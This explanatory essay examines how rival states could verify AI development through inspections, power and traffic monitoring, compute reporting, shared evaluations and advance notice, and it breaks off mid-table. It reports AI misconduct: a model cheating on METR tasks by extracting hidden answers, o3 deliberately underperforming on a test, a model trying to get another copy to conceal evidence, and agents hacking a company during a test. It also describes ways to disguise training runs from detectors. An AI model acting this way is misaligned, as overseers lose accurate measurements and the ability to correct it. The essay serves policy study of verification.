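If a data centre's operator doubled the defence ministry's share of the chips overnight, the halls would look the same the next day. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the general point that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that separate permitted from prohibited computing. Observers would therefore need more than a tour to learn how the chips are being used.

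| Question | What the tour shows | Access that could answer it | What that access would also reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large is the site? | Buildings, power supply, number of chips | None beyond the tour | Roughly how much computing the country can call on |
| Is a training run under way? | Nothing certain | Power measurements, network traffic or job logs | The pace of the company's experiments, its outages and bottlenecks |
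| Who are the customers? | Nothing | Account and billing records | Names of private clients and of military units |
| Is a particular task military? | Nothing | The instructions and the model's answers | Customers' private data and possibly war plans |
| What is the company training? | Nothing | Code, training data and weights | The company's methods, and the model itself if anyone can copy it |

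Customer records might not show whether a use is military, because a contractor can buy computing for an army. Even the text of a request can be ambiguous, since a plan for moving 400 lorryloads of food to a depot could be for a supermarket or an army.

Observers at a military exercise have an easier job than inspectors at a data centre. Tanks are military whatever the host says about them, and the host cannot convert a battalion to civilian use overnight. The host can also protect its secrets without defeating the purpose of the visit. Vaynman and Volpe note that the CFE Treaty limited when and where inspectors could go, which let them count tanks without learning too much about the wider forces. A data centre operator can't close off the sensitive part, because the same chips may do both the secret work and the work that the observers came to check.

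*Proving the Negative* (Daley, *War on the Rocks*, August 2026) places large computing clusters between two of Vaynman and Volpe's examples, the missile silo and the fermenter. A cluster is large and fixed like a silo, but it can serve different purposes, like a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. To test the idea, Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From the answers, they could work out how quickly the country can mobilise its computing and which sites support national security work.

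He expects this to create a cycle. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which leaves its rival less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, since the software that finds a hidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records.

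The 1963 argument over a nuclear test ban was similar. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' calculations. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

### Confirming one fact and hiding the rest

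Inspectors have sometimes avoided this trade-off by measuring only one thing. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and Help Net Security explains that the two had identical first stages. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors told the missile types apart with a neutron detector, which disturbed the host's operations very little.

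Researchers are looking for something similar for AI, and electric power is a promising candidate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. His software learned the pattern of the declared work, idling and answering requests, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, even when the training was disguised. It also caught all 188 training episodes he hid among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds.

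The method needs an initial recording that contains no hidden training. When Kimpson slipped 18 windows of training into the 340 that set the alarm level, the software missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no warning that anything was wrong. The experiment was also small, using one chip and a model far smaller than any frontier model. It produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate separate monitors on 50,000 chips would raise about 136,000 false alarms a day.

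A single power meter for the whole site would avoid some of these problems. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present software that uses this rhythm to detect training. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

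They also tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step worked, hiding training from the software in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the software still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model.

However, all the power data came from a simulation in which the training run used nine-tenths of the computing power. In a shared data centre like the one above, other customers' workloads might mask the rhythm. Other machines with a similar cycle could also trigger the alarm.

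Another approach checks the data entering and leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that turns all this traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data changes. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. Later it can pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, where computers compare it with the operator's account and no inspector reads it. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing this.

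Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version within months, but they leave parts of the problem to other researchers, including guarding the building against hidden connections and working out how to repeat a model's calculations exactly. The device would catch the results of secret work on their way out, but it would not stop the work itself.

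*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check a model's calculations. The company running the model saves hashes at many points, and the client chooses a few small stretches to run again inside a protected area of a chip. This suits a business that doubts its supplier, but it would be harder for rival states to use because both would have to trust the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique can rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary. They designed their own device so that neither side has to trust the other's processors.

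Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) reviewed the whole field and concluded that an operator could probably get around the hardware methods until research advances considerably. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner because they need little new technology. Nobody knows, however, how well these would work against a state that is determined to hide something and can threaten its employees.

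A power meter may show that a site is training a model, but it could hardly show whether a business or an army is using a finished model, which is the question in the defence ministry's case. All these technical checks are therefore better suited to easing a rival's fear that a hidden training run will produce a sudden lead. The secure facility in the hashing scheme could in principle search for military content, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as military, and a defence ministry would have to send its plans there, which it would be very unlikely to do.

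Vaynman and Volpe have since proposed changing the technology to make military AI easier to recognise. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) calls for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would give military systems watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols, and companies would join to win government contracts and stay in valuable markets. The missile silos are an encouraging precedent, since separation made those talks easier, but the superpowers built silos for their own military reasons. A label on military AI would mainly help the other side by showing it what to attack in a war, and a state that wanted to cheat could leave the label off.

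Daley asks for "filterability", meaning the host can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. He also wants American and Chinese experts to test monitoring methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, and their work later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades. A test programme for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles.

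### How far observation and inspection carry over

Some proposals still copy the older inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends audits of major data centres and surprise inspections of suspicious ones, modelled on those of the chemical weapons inspectorate. But it combines them with reports from the chips themselves and customer logs from cloud companies, because inspectors would learn so little from walking through the building.

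Observers who walk through a declared site can still confirm that it exists, is about as large as the host said and has its chips in place. They would learn most at a site with a single purpose, so governments that wanted useful visits would first have to separate military from commercial computing. Companies might object, since shared data centres let them assign chips to whichever customer needs them.

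A confidence-building visit also has to prove less than arms control verification does. It doesn't have to show that no violation has taken place anywhere, and a rival may find partial evidence better than none. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a similar argument about far more ambitious controls: states could restrict the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without a perfect balance between openness and security. This weakens the case for giving up on every measure in the dead zone.

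An ordinary tour still provides little evidence that a state has no secret military programme, because a state with one could show the same halls and racks. To provide stronger evidence, the host would usually have to let visitors inspect the logs.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules about behaviour instead of limits on what states possess. A government can see the effects of an attack on its network without entering a foreign data centre. But it can respond only once the damage has begun, and it still has to find out who was responsible.

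## Reporting capability instead of counting equipment

A government can also try to reassure a rival by reporting what it has, without letting anyone into a data centre. Nuclear rivals have done this with very short forms. The US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012) describes two arsenals in six numbers. In March 2012 the United States had 812 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,737 warheads counted on them, and 1,040 launchers and bombers in all. Russia had 494, 1,492 and 881. A similar form for AI would also need units that can be counted.

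### Why tanks and missiles fit on a form

Tanks and missiles are separate objects, so two officials who count them at the same depot should reach the same total. Some records identify individual items. One country's return to the United Nations arms register lists 99 Leopard tanks sold to a German company for rebuilding, and a single deactivated fighter aircraft with its registration number.

The items are also roughly comparable. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE Treaty), published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 1993, defines a battle tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes empty and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn full circle. Some tanks were much better than others, but they were similar enough for each alliance to accept the same ceiling of 20,000.

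When it was unclear how to classify a piece of equipment, its physical features settled the question. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Existing Types* covers the MT-LB, a light armoured vehicle with several uses. A state could take one out of the personnel carrier category by removing the infantry seats on the left and welding the ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points, and an inspector could climb in and check the welds.

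Stocks of weapons change slowly, even in wartime. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017) records that Ukraine's declared battle tanks fell by 100 that year, or about 5%, to 1,818. The number of American warheads counted under New START fell by 16% in eight and a half years, from 1,737 in March 2012 to 1,457 in September 2020, according to US State Department figures.

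Finally, weapons can be recognized from the outside. Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999), states supplied photographs of each major weapon type from the side, top and front so that other states knew what to look for.

Even these counts depended on conventions about what to include. The UK Ministry of Defence (2014) reported that the number of British Merlin helicopters counted under the CFE Treaty had dropped from 28 to 17 in a year. The Royal Navy was taking them over, and the treaty did not cover its aircraft. Anyone who knew that rule could work out where the helicopters had gone.

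### From chips to training compute

Chips are the closest AI equivalent to tanks, and they are discrete and countable. But a rival fears what a country can do with its chips, which it has to infer from the chip count in three steps. Some information is lost at each step. Chips supply training compute, training compute helps to produce a capable model, and a capable model gives a state power if the state can put it to use.

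Training compute itself is easy to estimate from a model's design. Engineers use the approximation

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers in the weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads. To process one token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the formula counts only the active parameters.

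Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11 parameters) × (2 × 10^13 tokens), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same formula reproduces the European Commission's figure of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

In another example, the Commission calculates training compute from hardware use. A model with only 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had about a quarter of the other model's parameters but used almost nine times as much compute, so a model's size is a poor guide to the compute used to train it.

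That example implies that each chip performs about 4.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, the data centre with 50,000 chips from the previous section could finish the hypothetical run in under six days. In a year it could do 64 such runs, or one run of 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP. It could also do no training and spend the year answering customers' requests, and a report of 50,000 chips would be the same in each case.

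The count of chips may also miss some that matter, because a company can rent computing abroad or split a run between sites. Daley expects governments to argue over how to add up the parts of a distributed run.

Governments would also have to agree on what belongs in the total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) already set detailed rules for companies. Companies must count the computing used for the main training run, for later fine-tuning and for generating private training data, including data they throw away. They may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only added to their staff's knowledge.

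They may also leave out the training of "parent" models used in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. If the hypothetical model were the parent of a smaller one that took 10^24 FLOP to train, the smaller model's entry would leave out 92% of the training compute behind it. This may be sensible for a regulator that sees both models, but a foreign government might see only the smaller one's entry.

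The Commission accepts a compute estimate if the true figure is within 30% of the reported one. For a report of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.56 × 10^25. With the same margin, a defence ministry that reported 250 tanks could have anywhere from 175 to 325. The margin matters much less for AI, because the link between compute and capability is far looser than 30%.

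### From training compute to capability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that the computing needed falls to about a third each year, so a training run that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. At that rate, a developer could match the hypothetical model, which took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP a year later.

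This undermines reports of training compute. A government could declare a third of last year's compute and still have a new model as capable as last year's. Or it could declare the same amount as last year and appear to have made no progress, even though its developers had made a year's worth.

A diplomat could correct for this if the rate were known, but estimates differ widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, and shows that the gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. At 10^16 FLOP, tiny by today's standards, the gain over the decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would give over the same period.

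All of these figures leave out much of what developers do after the main training run, which now includes a great deal of further training, for instance on problems whose answers a computer can check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that this post-training adds a further threefold gain each year. Multiplied together, the two gains come to ninefold a year.

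| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Compute to match the 1.2 × 10^25 model a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments at very small scale | about 1.35-fold | 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Average of the 22,000-fold estimate | about 2.7-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Commonly used estimate | about 3-fold | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The same, plus post-training | about 9-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The lowest figure almost certainly does not apply to a frontier model, because the experiments behind it used about a billionth as much compute. The highest depends on a company's informal guess. Even without those two, the estimates differ threefold for a single year, and the gap compounds to ninefold after two years.

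An average may also be the wrong measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 scale, measured logarithmically, to developers replacing an older design with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If progress comes in jumps like these, the next one could suddenly make last year's figures misleading, and the company that finds it will have no reason to tell a foreign government.

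*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a more direct check. It looks for newer models that match an older frontier model's estimated capability and compares how much compute each needed. But its data include too few older models of different sizes to show whether the rate at which compute requirements fall depends on scale, which is what a government would most need to know about a rival's largest runs.

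### From capability to usable power

A model's owner can get more out of it without training it again, by letting it reason longer about a problem or having it produce 100 answers and pick the best. Daley points out that this extra computing when the model is used can add new capabilities. A ministry that gave its model 100 times as much computing per question during a crisis might get much better plans, and nothing on its form would change.

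Copying causes an even bigger problem for an inventory. When the Leopard tanks in the UN register went to Germany, the seller had 99 fewer and the buyer had 99 more, so anyone could check one country's return against the other's. But a state that gives a model's weights to an ally still has them. A company also keeps its weights when a spy steals a copy, so its inventory would look the same after the theft.

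Making another copy also takes almost no time, since a 200-gigabyte weights file would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes. After that, only the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. If each copy needs eight chips, the data centre with 50,000 could run 6,250 copies, while a rival with the same file and 800 chips could run 100. Both states would truthfully report having one model, though the first could do over 60 times as much work with it.

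The number of running copies of a model would be a better measure, but it could change every hour, because an operator starts more copies when customers are busy and shuts the extra ones down at night. In a war, an army could take over most of the chips that run these copies, and the peacetime figure would not show how quickly it could do so.

Some AI capability never becomes military power. CNAS warned in 2021 that AI systems can do well in a laboratory but fail badly when conditions change. Models have improved a lot since then, but an army still has to connect them to its own data, test them and train people to rely on them to the right degree. A state whose army uses the second-best model well may be more dangerous than the state with the best model.

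### Exchanging test results

Rivals could learn what each other's models can do by exchanging the results of capability evaluations, tests such as benchmarks or simulated cyberattacks. They would then not have to infer capability from compute, which is only weakly related to it. Governments have some results to exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company previewed its new models' capabilities to the American government before launch and, at the government's request, began the launch with a small group of trusted partners.

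A test score depends much more than an equipment count on the people who produce it. For example, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

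The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
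|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

All three figures come from the same model and the same attempts, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. To judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, METR instead relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. A foreign government that received only a number would not have this context.

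How cheating should be scored also depends on what the reader wants to learn. Counting it as failure makes sense for measuring whether a model can do honest programming work. But a rival that fears cyberattacks would want to know whether the model can break into a system and take information it was not meant to see, and using that skill counts as failure in the 11.3-hour figure.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its task, tools and memory. A model that solves 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness used for every company's models might solve 95% with one that its developer built to manage memory better.

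The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score may be more useful to a worried government, because an opponent would use whatever software worked best. Two states could report their scores honestly and still mislead each other if one used the standard harness and the other used its own.

Governments could address these problems by agreeing on the tasks, the harness, the computing allowed for each attempt and the treatment of cheating, then exchanging complete records instead of a single score. They would still need to keep the tasks secret, since developers can train a model on questions they have seen. But a state that wrote a secret test on, say, attacking power grids would reveal to its rival what it was worried about.

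### Tests that the model or the government can spoil

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its test environment.

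A model can deliberately score low on a test, as has happened in some experiments. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 came across a document warning that a system might not be released if it scored too well on a chemistry test. In its written reasoning, o3 then decided to get some of the answers wrong. The experimenters had set up the situation to see whether this would happen, so the case does not show how common such behaviour is in normal tests.

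METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models show far fewer faults, METR may become more worried, since the models might have learned to hide them. One incident that OpenAI shared with METR already involved an attempt to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR says that telling whether a model has fewer faults or is hiding them requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A rival state would be very unlikely to get that access.

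Governments have reasons of their own to distort results. A state might understate its capability because it wants to avoid provoking a rival into a larger effort, or to keep an advantage for a crisis. American officials already suspect China of understating its capability in earlier negotiations. A state might also overstate its capability because it wants to deter an attack, attract allies or help its companies sell. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles, and many Americans believed their country had fallen behind. By 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than Americans had feared.

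Satellites cannot verify a model's reported capability. If the other side can watch a test, exaggerating is fairly hard because the model has to solve the tasks in front of witnesses. But the host can easily understate capability by using a poor harness, allowing too little computing or bringing last year's model. A witnessed high score therefore shows that a state has at least that much capability, provided the model had no access to the answers beforehand. A low score shows very little, and a state that wanted to calm its rival would offer one.

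Independent testers would help, but the terms they work under affect how far others can rely on their findings. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. The review did not change METR's conclusions, and METR considers such a review reasonable for protecting trade secrets. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, and a Chinese official would probably be at least as cautious.

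### The case for counting compute

Because test results are so easy to manipulate, compute is again the least bad quantity to report. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for compute on the grounds that large amounts of it are detectable, quantifiable and concentrated in few hands. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use good covered by nuclear export rules has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

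Compute can also be reported earlier than capability, because developers have to plan it before they know what the model will be able to do. Several governments therefore use compute thresholds to trigger notice or closer scrutiny.

There is some evidence that compute tracked progress well at the frontier. Belfield estimates that training compute rose 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 (2 × 10^21 FLOP) and GPT-4 in 2023 (2 × 10^25 FLOP). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better training methods added the equivalent of another 5-fold to 50-fold increase over the same period. Most of the growth therefore came from compute, which outsiders can count. This is less clear for the years since then, when developers have relied much more on post-training and on compute used to run the models.

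Most supporters of compute as a measure also criticize it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one for now. Belfield says that his proposals would be much less compelling if methods improved significantly or if developers could spread training over many places. Daley defends training compute as a near-term indicator that gives warning of a large training run, but does not claim that it measures capability.

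These criticisms are serious for judging what a particular model can do, but they matter less for identifying who is at the frontier. A leading company can use the better methods too, usually with more chips than anyone else has. A small developer that reaches last year's level with a third of the compute has not overtaken the leader. But last year's level may already be enough to help someone break into a bank or a ministry, and a measure that concentrates on the leaders would miss that risk.

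An inventory of chips can still give a rival an upper bound on scale. If a country's complete stock were 50,000 H100 chips, its largest possible training run in a year would be about 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP might be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of such chips. That run would take about 260 years on the country's 50,000 chips, so a rival could rule it out without inspecting code or relying on test scores. The rival could also calculate the maximum number of copies of a known model that the country could run at once.

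The bound holds only if the inventory is complete, and a state could hide chips or rent them elsewhere, so the inventory would still need some on-site checks. The capability a state could reach within the same bound would also rise each year. With methods improving threefold a year, 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP next year would do as much as 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP would do today.

An upper bound is most useful to a government that fears another country will suddenly pull ahead of everyone else, because doing so would probably take an enormous number of chips. It is much less useful to a government that fears a cyberattack, since a few copies of one good model might be enough for an attack and almost any country's chip inventory would be large enough to run them.

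## Giving advance notice of AI development

An inventory of chips gives a rival a rough idea of what a country could do in a year. A government can also announce a particular activity shortly before it happens, so that a rival who detects it does not mistake it for something worse. The Vienna Document, for example, calls for 42 days' notice of large military exercises. For such a system to work, governments must first define the "notifiable events" they promise to tell each other about. They have not agreed on any for foundation models, and the measures that Shoker and colleagues collected in 2023 did not include advance notice.

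### Why missile launches suit advance notice

Early-warning radar crews have very little time to decide whether a launch is an attack. In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for American missiles fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the radar crews. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) describes launch notices as one of the few tools left for reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war.

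At first, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give only limited notice of missile launches. Under a 1971 agreement, each had to announce launches that would leave its territory in the direction of the other. A 1972 agreement added warnings to ships and aircraft, but these did not have to mention a missile. In May 1988, the two governments took a broader notification rule from the draft of a large arms treaty and signed it separately, three years before they finished the treaty.

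The 1988 agreement, whose text the U.S. Department of State has published, has only six short articles. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before it launches a long-range missile from land or from a submarine, including the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. A notice is valid for four days, and the state need not send another if it delays the launch within that time or cancels it. For a submarine launch, the state need only name the sea or the quarter of an ocean where the launch will take place. The state also decides how large an impact area to declare.

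The agreement has outlasted related arms treaties. Russia kept sending notices after it suspended New START, and Alberque and colleagues report that it notified Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. They found no accusations by either side of a breach after New START expired in February 2026, although most information about compliance is confidential.

The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extended advance notice of launches to about 150 states and to rockets that carry satellites. Under the text, as reprinted by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notices should include the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The Code has a weaker record. China, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea have not joined. Russia stopped sending notices in 2008, complaining among other things that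 the United States was not complying. The United States began sending them only in 2010.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to a more ambitious plan, a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. It never opened, because the two governments disagreed about missile defence and could not settle who would pay or be liable. Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow, clearly defined notices last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail.

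### Five tests for a notifiable event

Missile launches work well for reasons that other events may not share. These reasons suggest five tests.

- The event is sharply defined. The 1988 agreement covers every launch of the two missile types, so nobody has to judge whether a launch is important enough. By contrast, a 2014 memorandum between the United States and China on "major military activities" does not oblige either to announce any particular activity.
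- The notifying state knows of the event in time. Armed forces plan a missile test well ahead. Accidents fail this test, as when India launched a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake in 2022, and they need a different kind of measure.
- The other side can partly check the notice. SIPRI points out that the Hague Code has no mechanism for verifying notices, but a state with its own radars and satellites can detect a launch that nobody announced.
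- The notice comes before the fear it should prevent. The 24 hours matter because a radar crew needs the explanation before the missile appears on the screen.
- The notice gives away little. An American official learns roughly where and when a Russian missile will fly, but not how well it works.

Advance notice works less well for large military exercises, as Russia showed by splitting some up and holding "snap" exercises. But neighbours could still see the troops and challenge the claim that an exercise was too small to announce.

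### Six candidates

The table applies the tests to six events in AI development. It assumes that companies tell their own government what they are about to do, which may require new legal powers.

| Event | Sharply defined? | Known in time? | Partly checkable? | Before the fear? | Gives away little? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run above a compute threshold | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
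| A model crosses a capability threshold | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| First internal deployment | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Public release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Start of largely automated AI research | No | No | No | In principle | No |
| A major data centre comes into service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Data centres and public releases are the best suited to advance notice, but a rival can find out about both without it. Satellites can photograph a large data centre while it is still being built. Operators open such sites hall by hall, so governments would have to choose what counts as the opening, such as the day a site first draws 500 megawatts. Even with early notice, a rival would not learn what the chips were being used for, so the notice would not ease any particular fear.

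A notice of public release would be more useful. With a week's warning, a government could repair its most exposed systems before criminals got the model. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall published weights. But the notice would come too late for a rival worried about covert military use or a sudden lead, since the developer, and perhaps its government, would already have been using the model.

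A large training run starts much earlier. Belfield observed in 2024 that such a run takes months and a lot of planning, and that a leading company carried out only one or two a year. The definition is rated "partly" because even with a numerical threshold, governments would have to agree on what counts towards it. Developers also keep training finished models, sometimes for months, and someone has to decide whether this counts as a new run.

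An auditor could also partly check these notices. Belfield describes a proposal in which the auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an unannounced training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets. However, a chip may also fail to respond in time because it is serving customers, and a rival state would have to trust whoever sends the puzzles.

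A capability threshold comes closest to what a rival wants to know, but it does badly on the tests. The developer may discover the capability only after training or, as Belfield notes, even after release. The definitions are also loose. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one of the two conditions for the "Critical" level of hacking ability is that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Two governments could argue for months over what "many" and "hardened" mean. The rival also can't test an unreleased model, and the notice would give the rival information it would otherwise need spies to get.

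Internal deployment is easier to date, but it usually happens in steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company introduced Astra, which it released in September 2026, to its own staff. The model first had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI then allowed only restricted use for a period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. A rule could require notice before the last step, but nobody outside the company would see that step happen.

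Some dangers also arise before internal deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that the agents that broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July were taking a test of their hacking skills. A notice that OpenAI's staff were about to start using the model would have come too late.

The automation of research is the hardest event to assign a date to, because staff hand over their work to AI a little at a time. OpenAI expects models to "soon drive most security work" (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), and AI may take over research just as gradually. Governments could set a numerical trigger, such as AI systems doing half of a company's research tasks. But the company would have to produce the figure itself, and the figure would show a rival how fast the company's research was speeding up.

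The start of a training run is therefore the most promising time to give notice to ease fears that a rival will suddenly take the lead. Notice of public releases could be added with little extra burden, mainly to limit misuse.

### The European rule

The European Union already requires companies to give notice based on training compute. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission must publish a list of the models that pose such a risk.

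Requiring developers to report runs they foresee can move the notice from after training to before it. A data centre with 50,000 chips, like the one in the earlier examples, would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than five days and finish a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP about a day later. A notice sent two weeks after the run passed the threshold would come almost two weeks after training ended. But if the company had settled its plans 30 days before training began, it would have to notify the Commission at least 16 days before the start.

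The duty has applied since August 2025. Companies send these notices in confidence, so outsiders can't easily tell how early they arrive. The United States had a similar rule under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Belfield writes that governments had previously learned about new frontier models only when companies announced them or chose to give notice. American companies can still give notice voluntarily. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra.

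Unlike a notice to a rival government, a notice to a regulator starts a process of supervision. The Commission can demand documents, correct a wrong estimate and fine the company, and it isn't competing with the company to build a better model. A rival government has no such powers, and it may pass what it learns to a competing laboratory. Companies can therefore send the Commission a detailed file, but a notice to a rival should be short.

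A government could give short notice that a developer in its country plans to start a training run of between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP within 30 days of 1 March. The notice would omit the company, the site and the methods, much as a notice under the 1988 US-Soviet agreement on ballistic missile launches need not identify the submarine. The rival government would have to decide whether to believe the notice without seeing the records that support it.

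### What notices about GPT-6 Astra would have shown

The public first heard about Astra on 2 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that the model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) reports that each proof cost about $2,000 to generate. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before after several days of tests.

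On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. It said it would release the model soon but declined to say when, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The rollout began two days later with customers in a programme called Daybreak, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports.

| Rule | When it would have produced a notice | What a rival would have learned |
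|---|---|---|
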